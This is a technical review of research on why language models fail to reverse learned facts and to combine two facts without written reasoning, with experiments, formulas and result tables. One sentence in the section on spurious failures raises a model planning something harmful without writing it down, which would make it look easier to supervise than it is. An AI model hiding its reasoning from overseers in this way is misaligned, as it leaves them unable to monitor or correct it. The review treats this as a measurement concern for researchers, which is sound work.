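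These experiments make a good case that either fault is enough to prevent reversal in a small, artificial setting. They are weaker evidence about large commercial models, whose internal representations Wang and Sun did not examine. Wang and Sun acknowledge that the remedies also depend on help from the designers, who must know where in the network a concept's vector will be. The designers also build into the memory layer the assumption that each name belongs to one concept, which would hinder learning if a person had two names.

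If Wang and Sun are right, training a model on the missing direction adds a second record of the fact, unconnected to the first, and does not address the cause. The model would answer the reversed question from that second record.

### Adding the reverse to the text

The most direct remedy is to add the missing direction to the training data. Golovneva and colleagues train a model on each text twice, once as written and once reversed. The reversed copy can keep chosen pieces, such as names, in their normal order.

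Reversed training text needs to keep names whole. Reversed token by token, "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" starts with "Hawthorne Uriah" and gives the title as "Melodies Abyssal". A question about what Uriah Hawthorne composed needs an answer that starts with "Abyssal", but the reversed text has only taught the model to start with "Melodies". Kitouni and colleagues confirmed this with invented pairs of keys and values, each a few tokens long. Left-to-right training gave 100% accuracy on forward questions and 0% on reversed ones. Adding text reversed token by token changed neither figure, but reversing the order of the entities while keeping each intact solved the task.

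Training on reversed text can also teach a model to treat one-way relations as if they held both ways, even though "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice. In a second task, the statements linked three entities, A to B to C, and the model had to say what came after B or what came before it. When the reversed text looked like ordinary text, the model got about half of the questions right and gave the entity from the wrong side in 44% of cases. With special tokens around the reversed passages, accuracy rose to 100% in both directions.

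Golovneva and colleagues' method depends on how well the entities in real text are identified beforehand. Coda-Forno and colleagues add that changing the data in this way may distort the statistics of the language the model learns.

*On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to generate the additional text. Models easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so one can show a model the training documents, have it write down what follows from them, and add these inferences to the fine-tuning data. This is more flexible than mechanical reversal, because the model can rephrase the fact properly and leave out statements that don't follow. But it still works by putting the reverse direction into the training text. A related paper, *Latent Learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), argues that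 models need a memory of past experiences to draw on, in addition to what they have learned in their weights.

### Hiding words and filling them in

Other remedies keep the text the same and change what the model has to predict. In masked language modelling, the training procedure hides some tokens, and the model fills them in using the text on both sides. If it hides A in "A B", the model must predict A from B. In the four-token table, one step on this example would raise W[B, A] from 0 to 0.75, a change that left-to-right training never makes.

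The older form of the method, used for BERT, hides a fixed share of the tokens, usually 15%. It works poorly for learning facts about entities with long names, because it seldom hides a whole name at once and the model can guess the missing part from the rest. In Kitouni and colleagues' key-value task, a model trained with a fixed share scored 21% on forward questions and 22% on reversed ones. When the share varied at random from 0 to 100%, the model scored 100% on both.

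The advantage shrank as the data became more realistic. On biographies of 10,000 invented people, the random-share method found the right name from a date of birth 68% of the time, against 0% for left-to-right training, but learning this took many times more passes through the data than learning the forward direction. On Wikipedia passages, the method raised a small model's accuracy on reversed questions only from 4.3% to 7.9%, and lowered its forward accuracy from 14% to 11%. Predicting any part of a text from any other part is much harder than predicting the next token, which Kitouni and colleagues regard as the main drawback of the approach.

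Masked diffusion models are also trained by hiding a random share of the text. They write by starting from a fully masked passage and filling it in over several rounds. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from Nie and colleagues (2025), is a prominent example. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* compares LLaDA and another diffusion model, Dream-7B, with three left-to-right models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. All five were fine-tuned on facts in one direction only. On reversed questions about parents and children, the diffusion models scored between 43.7% and 54.0%, and the left-to-right models between 0.5% and 15.9%. On facts from the T-REx dataset, the diffusion models scored 81.5% and 35.0%, and no left-to-right model exceeded 2.8%.

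One of the left-to-right models, Qwen-3.5-4B, is designed for reasoning. It answered at least 99% of the forward parent–child questions correctly and at most 3% of the reversed ones. The parent–child pairs came from Berglund and colleagues' set of celebrities, so a few of these families were probably in some of the models' pretraining data, but that would apply to both kinds of model.

Masking trains a model to predict an earlier name from a later one, but that doesn't fully explain why it can answer reversed questions. Suppose the training text is "Alice's child is Bob". With "Alice" hidden, the model learns to fill a blank at the start of the sentence using the name at the end. The reversed question, "Bob's parent is …", has the name at the start and the blank at the end, and the model has never practised predicting Alice from Bob in that arrangement.

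The paper's answer, for a one-layer model, is that the evidence Bob provides for Alice is a product of two quantities:

contribution to Alice's score = α × Y[Alice, Bob]

Y[Alice, Bob] has the same role as W[Bob, Alice] in the table above. It does not depend on the words' positions, but the attention weight α does, and α determines how much of the stored evidence reaches the blank. Training on the first arrangement raises Y, which also helps fill the blank in the second arrangement as long as enough attention still goes to Bob.

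One can test this account by changing how the model represents word positions. Some models add the position to each token's vector, so what the model stores about Bob depends on where his name appears in the sentence. Others let position affect only the attention weights. In one-layer models trained on ten-token sequences, reversed accuracy was 11.5% with positions in the vectors. It was 43.1% with RoPE, a common method that affects only attention, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which just adds a bias for distance to the attention score. A left-to-right model trained on the same task scored 0%.

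The ordering fits the theory well, but the proofs cover only one layer. In LLaDA and Dream, the researchers could only check for signs consistent with the proofs. For instance, a training step on the forward arrangement tended to move the weights in a direction that also helped with the reversed one. The theory also doesn't explain how a model comes to treat "parent" as the inverse of "child".

### One record of a fact or two

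Pan and colleagues (2025) applied masking to ordinary left-to-right models, without changing their architecture, in a method called masked fine-tuning. The model reads a passage with some words blanked out and is trained to predict the complete passage that follows. For a fact A > B, a training example might be "(blank) > B", then "A > B". The model has already read B when it predicts the A in the second part, so it is trained to predict A from B.

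Coda-Forno and colleagues compared this method with masked language modelling and with plain next-token training. They used four sets of invented facts:

- Simple Reversal has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. Nearly all of its 40,000 three-token statements appear in training, but 200 facts appear in the forward direction only.
- Nonsense Entities contains comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".
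- Fictional Celebrity is Berglund and colleagues' set of names and descriptions.
- Semantic Structure is a hierarchy of 110 categories with invented names, in which "gruds" (dogs) are a type of "abmes" (mammals).

The training data in each set included some of the facts in both directions, so the model could learn that the relations were reversible. The test used facts that the model had seen in only one direction. Models trained on next-token prediction scored near zero on the reversed questions in all four sets, and models trained with either masking method did clearly better. The table covers the three sets on which Coda-Forno and colleagues could also run their main experiment. In that experiment, they never masked the source, the entity that came first in the training sentence, so the model never had to predict it from the rest of the sentence.

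| Facts | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Source never masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Except on Simple Reversal, the first two columns come from different models, BERT-Large with 340 million parameters and Gemma-3 with 4 billion, so they do not compare the methods fairly. The last column is the most important. The models still had access to text on both sides of a blank and still had to fill in the relation and the second entity, but this did not help with reversal unless they also had to predict the source.

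Further tests on Simple Reversal showed that predicting the source is not always enough. Predicting it gave at least some success with masked fine-tuning, whatever else was masked, but with masked language modelling, only training that masked both the source and the target worked reliably. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never masked the target, B, the model saw it in every training example and used it to predict the other tokens, but scored 0% at completing the forward statement "A > …", so a model can evidently use a word as context throughout training without learning to produce it.

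The successful models were sensitive to the direction of the relation and had not merely learned that A and B go together. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this by giving them the beginning of a false statement, "glon are more dangerous than …", which a model with only a loose association would complete with "femp". The models never produced that completion.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether these models store one fact that they can read in both directions or two separate facts. They recorded the activity in the feed-forward layers just before the model answered, once for the forward fact and once for the reverse. They compared the two using cosine distance, which measures how much the directions of two vectors differ, and averaged the results over 20 facts. The activity for the forward and reverse versions of a fact was far apart. In the masked language models, the reverse version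 was about as far from the forward version as an unrelated fact was.

The records of a fact and its reversal could be far apart and still be separated by a standard step, just as the step from "man" to "king" in some word-vector systems is nearly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". To look for such a step, researchers subtracted the vector of the reverse fact from that of the forward fact, and trained a linear probe to tell this difference from the difference between two facts that were not reversals of each other. After masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish a step to the reversal from a step to an unrelated fact. In the masked language models, it mainly confused steps to the reversal with steps to other facts about the same source.

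Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. They add that the probe could find only linear structure, so the entries could still be linked in a more complicated but systematic way.

The distances also call for caution because the vectors are taken when the model is about to name B in one case and A in the other. Even a model with a single record of the fact would have to be in different states to give different answers, so some distance was expected. The probe is better evidence because it could have shown a difference between a reversal and a random jump. The two measures also give different results for which method groups facts more strongly by source, so the detailed arrangement of the entries is uncertain.

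The conclusion fits the theory of masked diffusion models, although that theory describes storage as "shared". The two arrangements of a sentence share only the evidence that B provides for A. The evidence that A provides for B is a separate entry in the table, and masking trains both entries. A model can therefore answer in both directions without having joined them into one fact, as Wang and Sun suspected of such remedies.

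### Whether the reverse must be trained directly

All of these remedies for ordinary text make the model predict A from B during training. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report an apparent exception in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They train a left-to-right model on forward facts, such as "Alice's husband is Bob", together with statements that link an entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These statements, which they call an identity bridge, contain no information about who is married to whom.

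A small calculation shows how they can help. Take a table with rows for Alice and Bob as the current entity and columns for Alice and Bob as the answer. The forward fact requires a positive score for Bob in Alice's row, and the identity statements require positive scores for Alice in her own row and Bob in his. Set these three scores to 1 and call the missing one g:

| Current entity | Answer: Alice | Answer: Bob |
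|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | g | 1 |

Many tables fit the training data. In the one-layer transformer that Ma and colleagues study, the table is the product of two trainable matrices, and gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a number that is lower when a table consists of fewer independent patterns. For the table above, the nuclear norm is about 2.24 if g is 0 and exactly 2 if g is 1, because the four equal scores then form a single pattern. Training therefore fills in the missing score g. Without the identity statements, the table contains only the score for Alice's husband. Its nuclear norm is 1 if g is 0 and 2 if g is 1, so g stays at 0 and the reversal curse appears.

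Once the gap is filled, Bob's row supports Alice and Bob equally, so the model has to use the relation in the question to choose between them. This works in the theory because Ma and colleagues give "wife" a vector exactly opposite to that of "husband", to represent what a model would have learned about such words in pretraining.

The result does not contradict the proof by Zhu and colleagues, because that proof treats the table as one matrix instead of a product of two. The identity statements also put Bob at the start of a training sentence, so training now updates his row.

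Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 randomly paired names. Statements of the form "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all. The model never learned to reverse the facts, and by the end it answered about 60% of questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob", having apparently learned to copy the name in the question. What did work was a set of three kinds of question, the first repeated six times:

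1. The name of Alice's husband is? Bob.
2. The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
3. The name of Bob is? Bob.

With these, the model answered about half of the reversed questions correctly, both for married couples and for parents and children. With forward facts alone, its accuracy stayed at zero. Changing the weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, moved accuracy between 12% and 55%. The length of the names mattered even more. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. This agrees with Wang and Sun's finding that names are a large part of the difficulty.

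The identity bridge may be a counterexample to other claims, but it is consistent with Coda-Forno and colleagues' claim that reversal requires training in which the model must predict the source, because Alice is the answer to the second question. The simpler version, "The name of Alice is Alice", also makes her the answer but fails, which if anything supports their further point that such training is not always sufficient.

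A stronger claim is that the model must be trained to produce Alice from Bob's name. The bridge is a counterexample to this claim, since the name "Bob" never appears in a question whose answer is "Alice". The model had to infer that what holds for "Alice's husband" also holds for Bob. Wang and Sun's models, which learned from vectors instead of names, are another counterexample. They were more successful, but their setup is further from real language.

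Still, the second question is very close to the missing fact. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" states the marriage in the reverse direction, with Bob described instead of named. Someone has to write such a sentence for every fact, and they could as easily write "Bob's wife is Alice". The bridge is therefore more useful as evidence of what left-to-right models can learn than as a practical remedy. With it, one small model filled in the direction it was never given for about half of the facts.

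## The gap between knowing two facts and combining them

A model may have both facts about Russ and Hay, each in the direction that the question needs, and still be unable to say where Russ's spouse was born. To measure how often this happens, researchers ask a model many two-hop questions, along with the two single-hop questions behind each one. They set aside every two-hop question for which the model got either single fact wrong. If K is the number of questions left, and C is the number of those that the model answers correctly, then

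compositionality gap = (K − C) / K

Suppose a model is given 1,000 two-hop questions and can recall both facts behind 600 of them. If it answers 360 of those 600 correctly, the gap is (600 − 360) / 600, or 40%. The calculation excludes the other 400 questions, even if the model answers some of them correctly.

Short definitions of the gap often leave the denominator unclear. Balesni and colleagues describe it as the fraction of two-hop questions for which a model knows the underlying facts but fails to combine them. A reader could take this to mean 240 out of 1,000, or 24%. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) use similar words in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, but in their results they divide by the number of questions whose facts the model knows, as in the formula above.

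With this denominator, a model can answer many more questions correctly while its gap stays the same. Suppose a larger model knows both facts behind 900 of the 1,000 questions and answers 540 of those correctly. It gets 180 more right than the smaller model, but its gap is still 40%. The comparison is also a little unfair to the larger model, because the 300 extra questions for which it knows both facts are probably about more obscure things.

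### Other reasons for a wrong answer

A model can get a two-hop question wrong because it lacks one of the facts. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's questions leads from Taq-i Kisra, a ruined palace, to Iraq and then to Iraq's capital, Baghdad. A model that doesn't know which country the palace is in will probably get the capital wrong. But it will also fail the first single-hop question, so the calculation excludes this case.

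The compositionality gap also excludes reversal failures, as long as the single-hop questions run in the same direction as the two-hop question. If a model has read only "Showing is the birthplace of Hay" and cannot get from Hay to Showing, it fails the second single-hop question and counts as not knowing that fact. This is an example of the reversal curse, in which the model can't retrieve a single fact in the required direction. The compositionality gap covers only pairs of facts that the model can retrieve in that direction. A test that checked a fact in one direction and then used it in the other could confuse the two problems. To avoid this, Balesni and colleagues always kept the two facts in logical order when they put them in the same training document.

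It is harder to rule out that the model misread the question, because "the capital of Hamlet's country" is a more complicated phrase than "Hamlet's country" or "the capital of Denmark". One check is to let the model write out its steps. If it then reaches the right answer, it can evidently understand the question, and its difficulty is in answering without writing out the steps.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test of three models with one to two billion parameters on twenty chains, such as The Lion King to Simba to Scar. Between them, the models answered 119 of 120 single-hop questions correctly, but each got only 11 to 14 of the twenty two-hop questions right. When they were wrong, they typically gave the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. A model that answers "Denmark" has connected Hamlet with his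 country, but it may have failed to look up the capital, or it may have taken the question to be about the country.

Qwen3-1.7B recalled all 40 single facts in this test, but it correctly answered only 12 of the 20 two-hop questions in one wording and 14 in another. Its gap was therefore 40% or 30%, depending on the wording. The difference of two answers could be due to chance, but it shows that a gap measured on 20 questions is only a rough estimate.

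### The first measurements and what followed

Press, Zhang and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They tested the GPT-3 family of models on Compositional Celebrities, a dataset whose questions each require two facts about celebrities and general knowledge. The models consistently failed to combine facts that they could recall one at a time. Larger models recalled more facts but were no better at combining them, so the gap did not shrink with size.

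A finding in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang et al., 2024) may help explain this. Larger models showed stronger signs of working out the bridge entity, but no stronger signs of using it to find the answer. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites both results as evidence that size alone does not solve the problem and that the second hop is the bottleneck.

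Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on newer models and a wider range of tasks. They had 18 tasks in all, some about facts (from a book to its author to the author's birth year) and others about words or numbers (add 100, then double the result). They compared many models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each:

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
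| Llama 3, 1 billion against 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion against 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 against DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o against o4-mini, a reasoning model | 49% | 18% |

In these results the gap does shrink with model size, though each increase helped less than the one before, and Llama 3 did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. This doesn't quite contradict Press and colleagues, because the tests were very different. Press and colleagues asked full questions about people. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave the model ten pairs of inputs and outputs, such as a park and a capital city, followed by a new input, so the model had to infer the task. Two of the four tasks in the table, the sum above and translating a word's opposite into Spanish, also didn't involve facts about the world.

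The reasoning models could use up to 2,000 tokens to write out their steps, so the last two rows do not measure latent reasoning. That makes the remaining gap more surprising. Some of it may come from the models failing to infer the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick decline to explain o4-mini's large improvement, because OpenAI does not publish how the model works and both o4-mini and GPT-4o can use external tools.

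They also measured the gap for one small model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, on all 18 tasks, and it ranged from 20% to 100%. How many single facts the model knew for a task did not correlate with how many it combined (r² = 0.00), so a test of single facts would not have helped predict which tasks it could do in two steps.

### Right answers without the bridge entity

The formula counts every correct answer as a success at combining facts, but a model can get the right answer in other ways, which researchers call shortcuts.

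The most obvious shortcut is for the model to have seen the first and last entities together. Taq-i Kisra stands near Baghdad, so a text about the ruin is likely to mention the city, whether or not it identifies Baghdad as Iraq's capital. Another of Khandelwal and Pavlick's questions leads from Mount Rainier National Park to the United States and then to Washington, D.C. The park is in the state of Washington, so the word "Washington" often appears near the park's name for a reason unrelated to the question.

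A model can also guess the most common answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) includes the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that answers by combining facts has to find her birth year, 1984, and then the host of the 1984 Games. But the United States is a good guess for any year, because it has hosted more Summer Olympics than any other country. It is also Johansson's country, so the two names must appear together in many texts.

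Sometimes the question contains the answer. For example, Khandelwal and Pavlick ask which city the maker of the Toyota Alphard has its headquarters in. Toyota is based in a city also called Toyota, so a model could answer correctly by copying that word from the question.

A fourth shortcut arises when a description is so familiar that it works as a name. Biographies put the phrase "17th US president" next to Andrew Johnson's name so often that a model may treat it as another name for him. The two-hop question "Who was the wife of the 17th US president?" then requires only one fact, his wife's name, because the model can skip the step of identifying the president. There is no sharp line between a description and a name, and a phrase's familiarity depends on the training text.

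Shortcuts make the gap look smaller than it is. In the invented example, suppose the model could use a shortcut on 200 of the 600 questions and got all of those right. It answered 160 of the other 400 correctly, so the gap was 40% overall but 60% on the questions that required combining the two facts.

They also complicate comparisons between models of different sizes. According to *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), which cites earlier work, scaling can make models worse at combining facts because it favours memorised shortcuts. A larger model might then score higher on ordinary questions but do no better, or even worse, on questions it can't answer from memory.

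How a model reaches a right answer doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the capital, but it does matter when a fact changes. Another of Khandelwal and Pavlick's chains leads from the NES-101, a games console, to Nintendo and then to its chief executive, Shuntaro Furukawa. If Nintendo appoints someone else and an engineer corrects that one fact in the model, a model that combines the two facts will give the new name, but one with a direct link from the console to Furukawa may still give the old one. A memorised answer is also no evidence that a model can combine two facts that nobody has put together before.

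### A test designed to exclude shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues, who also wrote the earlier paper on latent reasoning, built the SOCRATES dataset to deal with these problems. They chose relations and facts carefully, then excluded every question whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. They also removed cases where a model might guess the answer or benefit from a partial match between the question and the answer.

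They report a score called latent composability, which is roughly the share of questions a model answers correctly without writing out any steps, counting only questions whose facts it knows. This is about 1 minus the compositionality gap. The best models scored 80% when the bridge entity was a country, a gap of about 20%. They scored 5% when it was a year, as in the question about Scarlett Johansson, a gap of about 95%.

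The result for countries is good evidence that language models can combine facts without writing out the bridge entity, since the researchers had removed the easier explanations. The result for years is just as important. A single average over both kinds of question would describe neither and would mostly depend on how many of each the dataset contained. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that other studies have also found failures unstable across subjects and settings, which makes any single figure for the gap doubtful.

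The reason years are so much harder is less clear. Yang and colleagues found that models formed an internal representation of the bridge entity more often on the kinds of question they did well on, which suggests that the first step often fails on questions about years. This is only a guess, but training text may describe countries more often than years. An article about France lists its capital, language and president, whereas 1984 usually appears as the date of something else. This would fit the reversal experiments, in which a model could give an entity as an answer but could not start from it.

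The models did much better when they could write out their steps, so their low scores are unlikely to come simply from misreading the questions. They could find the bridge entity, but could use it only after writing it down. Yang and colleagues also found that the ability to combine facts without writing emerged during pretraining, so it does not depend on later training aimed at it.

The method's main weakness is that researchers can't be certain which entities appeared together in the training text. Companies rarely publish that text, and Balesni and colleagues point out that even filtering documents is notoriously difficult at that scale. They interpret Yang and colleagues' results as showing that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of the success on ordinary two-hop questions. Because filtering is so difficult, they caution against strong conclusions about how much.

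### When the test hides an ability

Balesni and colleagues call a correct answer that comes from memory or a shortcut a spurious success. They warn equally against spurious failures, in which an artificial set-up hides an ability the model has.

They could have made this error themselves if they had tested only pairs of invented facts from separate documents. They might then have concluded that language models cannot combine separately learned facts without writing out the intermediate step. That would have been wrong, because Llama 3 8B succeeded 20% of the time when one of the facts came from pretraining.

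Scoring can also produce spurious failures. In one of Khandelwal and Pavlick's examples, the model must translate the opposite of "bogus" into Spanish. They accept only "auténtico", the translation of the listed opposite, "authentic". A model might answer "authentic" when asked for the opposite alone, but translate "genuine" in the combined task and answer "genuino". This sensible answer would count as a failure to combine. The problem is less likely with facts such as a capital city, which usually have only one right answer.

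A score based on correct answers can also miss a weak ability. For the open models, Balesni and colleagues compared the probability of each right answer with the probability of answers drawn at random from the rest of the test. In one version of their experiment, the two facts appeared in the same document, separated by facts about ten other sets of people and cities. The model's answers were no better than chance, but it gave the right answers a higher probability than random ones. When the facts were in separate documents, the model did no better than chance even on this more sensitive measure.

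A spurious success leads people to expect a model to combine facts that it will fail to combine in practice. A spurious failure is worse if the question is whether a model could plan something harmful without writing it down, because it makes the model look easier to supervise than it is.

### What a fair test has to control

Testing whether models can combine real facts requires many controls, as a study by Balesni and colleagues shows. They gave 19 models random samples of 1,500 questions from a set of 71,569 compiled by Biran and colleagues, such as "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?" The models had to reply with a single noun phrase and no reasoning. Balesni and colleagues left out models trained to reason, such as OpenAI's o-series, because users can't always stop these from reasoning before they answer. They counted only questions for which a model knew both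 facts, and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the correct one so that differences in wording would not count as errors.

To detect shortcuts, the researchers also asked each question with part of it missing. Removing the band's name from the example leaves "Who is the founder of the record label?", and a model that still gives the right name has probably guessed a common answer. Removing the record label leaves "Who is the founder of The Centurians?", and a correct answer suggests that the model links the band directly to the label's founder. They excluded a question if the model answered either incomplete version correctly.

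Even with these precautions, direct answers were far worse than answers with written steps, although the difference seemed smaller in larger models. Many models scored zero on most question categories when they had to answer directly. With written steps, most models had some success in at least half of the categories.

Asking questions with a piece missing is a check that is easy to run and doesn't require access to the training text, but it is incomplete. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* points out that filtering at test time does not control for whether the two facts appeared together in pretraining. This can matter a great deal, because Balesni and colleagues found that models could sometimes combine two invented facts from the same training document but never from separate documents. The check can also discard real successes, since a model might know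 the direct link and also be able to combine the two facts.

A fair test therefore needs some control over the training text as well as the questions. Invented facts provide this control, but they can produce failures that don't reflect a real inability to combine facts. With real facts, researchers can search whatever training text is public for documents that contain both the first and last entities, though the search may miss some.

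Another option is to combine real facts that nobody would have had a reason to put together. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* gives the example of asking which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model can learn both facts from ordinary text, but hardly any text would connect Tesla to radon in this way. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the questions in this dataset correctly without writing any steps. That percentage covers all the questions, so calculating a compositionality gap would also require knowing how often the model knew both facts. A model will also sometimes guess correctly, because there are few possible answers in categories such as chemical elements. One way to estimate how much guessing contributes to the score is to compare the model's reply to each question with the correct answer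 to a different one and count the matches.

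## When the second fact is looked up too late

Some of the failures behind the compositionality gap may result from the order of the layers. To complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" by combining two facts, a model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, before it can look up his spouse, Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues tested six open models on such prompts and describe what happens when a model succeeds. In the lower layers, the hidden state at "Imagine", where the description of the bridge entity ends, comes to represent Lennon. In the middle layers, attention carries information about him to the last token, "is", where the model makes its prediction. The upper layers then retrieve Yoko Ono at that position.

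As with Russ and Hay, if the link from Lennon to Ono is stored in an earlier layer than the one where the model identifies Lennon, the model can't use it in that forward pass.

### How often the layers would be in the right order

To estimate roughly how often this could be a problem, suppose a model has 32 layers and each fact is stored in one of them, picked at random. Two facts can then be placed in 32 × 32 = 1,024 ways. In 32 of these, both facts are in the same layer, which doesn't work because a layer can't take its own output as input. The other 992 split evenly between the two orders, so the first fact is in an earlier layer than the second in 496 of the 1,024 placements, or about 48%.

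More layers would barely help. With L layers the probability is (1 − 1/L)/2, which is 49% for 80 layers and can never reach 50%.

Extra copies of the facts help much more. Suppose the model stores each fact twice and depth is continuous, so no two copies are at the same depth. The model can combine the facts if either copy of the first lies below either copy of the second, so it fails only if both copies of the second lie below both copies of the first. This happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders, so a usable order exists with probability 5/6, or about 83%. (With 32 separate layers, ties lower this to 82%.) With three copies of each fact, the probability would be 19/20.

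The calculation also implies that some facts should work as the second step in almost any question and others in almost none, even though the model recalls all of them when asked directly. If Lennon's marriage were stored only in layer 30, the model could look it up after finding a first fact in any of the 29 layers below, but if it were stored only in layer 3, the first fact would have to be in layer 1 or 2.

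The model is too simple. Moving information from "Imagine" to the last token can also take several layers. If the second fact had to be at least eight layers above the first, only 300 of the 1,024 arrangements, or 29%, would work. Real facts also aren't scattered evenly. The tracing experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J suggest that language models retrieve facts about a subject mostly in the early and middle layers. They also suggest that several layers contribute to each retrieval, so a fact spread over layers 5 to 15 might be partly usable from layer 10.

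The calculation also assumes random placement, which would give the same odds whether the bridge entity was a country or a year, but Yang and colleagues found that models did far better with countries. The figures of 48% and 83% therefore show how strongly the result depends on redundancy, but they don't predict how often a real model will succeed.

### A strong first step and a weak second

Yang et al. tested the two steps separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

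To test the first step, they applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the end of the description and recorded the log-probability of "Stevie", the first token of the bridge entity's name. They then changed the description so that it no longer referred to Stevie Wonder, by swapping either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model works out whom the description refers to, "Stevie" should be more probable with the original wording. By chance, it would be more probable half the time. At the best layer, it was more probable 71% of the time in the smallest model and 78% in the largest when they swapped the song, and 63% and 76% when they swapped the relation.

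The second step is harder to test, because the researchers had to find out whether the model uses the bridge entity once it has it. They compared the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt with its predictions for the single-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", using the score

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

p₂ and p₁ are the model's probabilities for every possible next token after the two-hop and single-hop prompts, respectively. H is the cross-entropy, which is larger when one set of probabilities matches the other poorly. The researchers then calculated how this score would change if they nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises the probability of "Stevie" fastest. If a model uses the bridge entity, a stronger representation of Stevie Wonder should bring the two sets of predictions closer together.

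Chance is again 50%, and a test on a model with random weights confirmed this. At their best layers, the three models reached 64%, 65% and 61%, from smallest to largest. So the first step became more reliable with size, but the second did not. In the smallest model, both steps succeeded in at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance.

The averages combine very different results for different types of question. For questions asking for the president of the country with a given national anthem, the second-step test succeeded in 82% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types showed what Yang et al. call strong evidence of the complete two-step process. They write in their abstract that the model uses this process in more than 80% of such prompts, but their threshold for the two steps together was 64% (80% of 80%).

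These percentages measure how often a score moves in the right direction, not how far it moves. They also include prompts about facts that the model may not know. A second-step score of 64% therefore does not mean that the model answers 64% of questions correctly. It does suggest that models often identify the bridge entity without using it well.

The lateness account offers a reason for this. In the smallest model, which has 32 layers, the signal for the bridge entity was clearest in layer 31, which seems to support the account strongly because hardly any layers remain for a second lookup. But the logit lens works poorly in early layers, so it may have missed a signal for Stevie Wonder there, and this experiment can't establish when the first step is complete.

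### The layers at which each entity appears

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes for this reason. They built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. To rule out shortcuts, they dropped any prompt that a model could answer with part of it removed.

For each model, they then sampled two groups of prompts. One group had 172 to 656 prompts for which the model answered both the full prompt and the first single-hop question correctly. The other had 202 to 595 prompts that the model got wrong despite answering both single-hop questions correctly.

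The researchers copied the hidden state at "Imagine" from each layer in turn into a second prompt. They counted the bridge entity, John Lennon, as present in a layer if the model named him in any attempt using that layer's state. The test was lenient because they inserted each state at every layer of the second prompt and sampled three replies each time, which gives about a hundred chances per state in a 32-layer model. The bridge entity appeared at the end of its description in 41% to 78% of cases.

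They looked for the answer at the last token in the same way. To find out when information moved there, they blocked attention from "Imagine" to the last token in seven layers at a time and checked whether the model's reply changed. They also looked for direct signs of the bridge entity at the last token. The table gives the average layer at which each event was first detectable. The number before each slash is for prompts the model answered correctly, and the number after it is for prompts it failed.

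| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Information moves | Answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 12.8 / 8.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 17.0 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 10.2 / 7.5 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 29.1 / 20.1 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.9 / 8.1 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
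| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 11.2 / 9.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

In every model, the three events came in the expected order when the answer was correct. This is good evidence that the bridge entity usually forms before the answer does.

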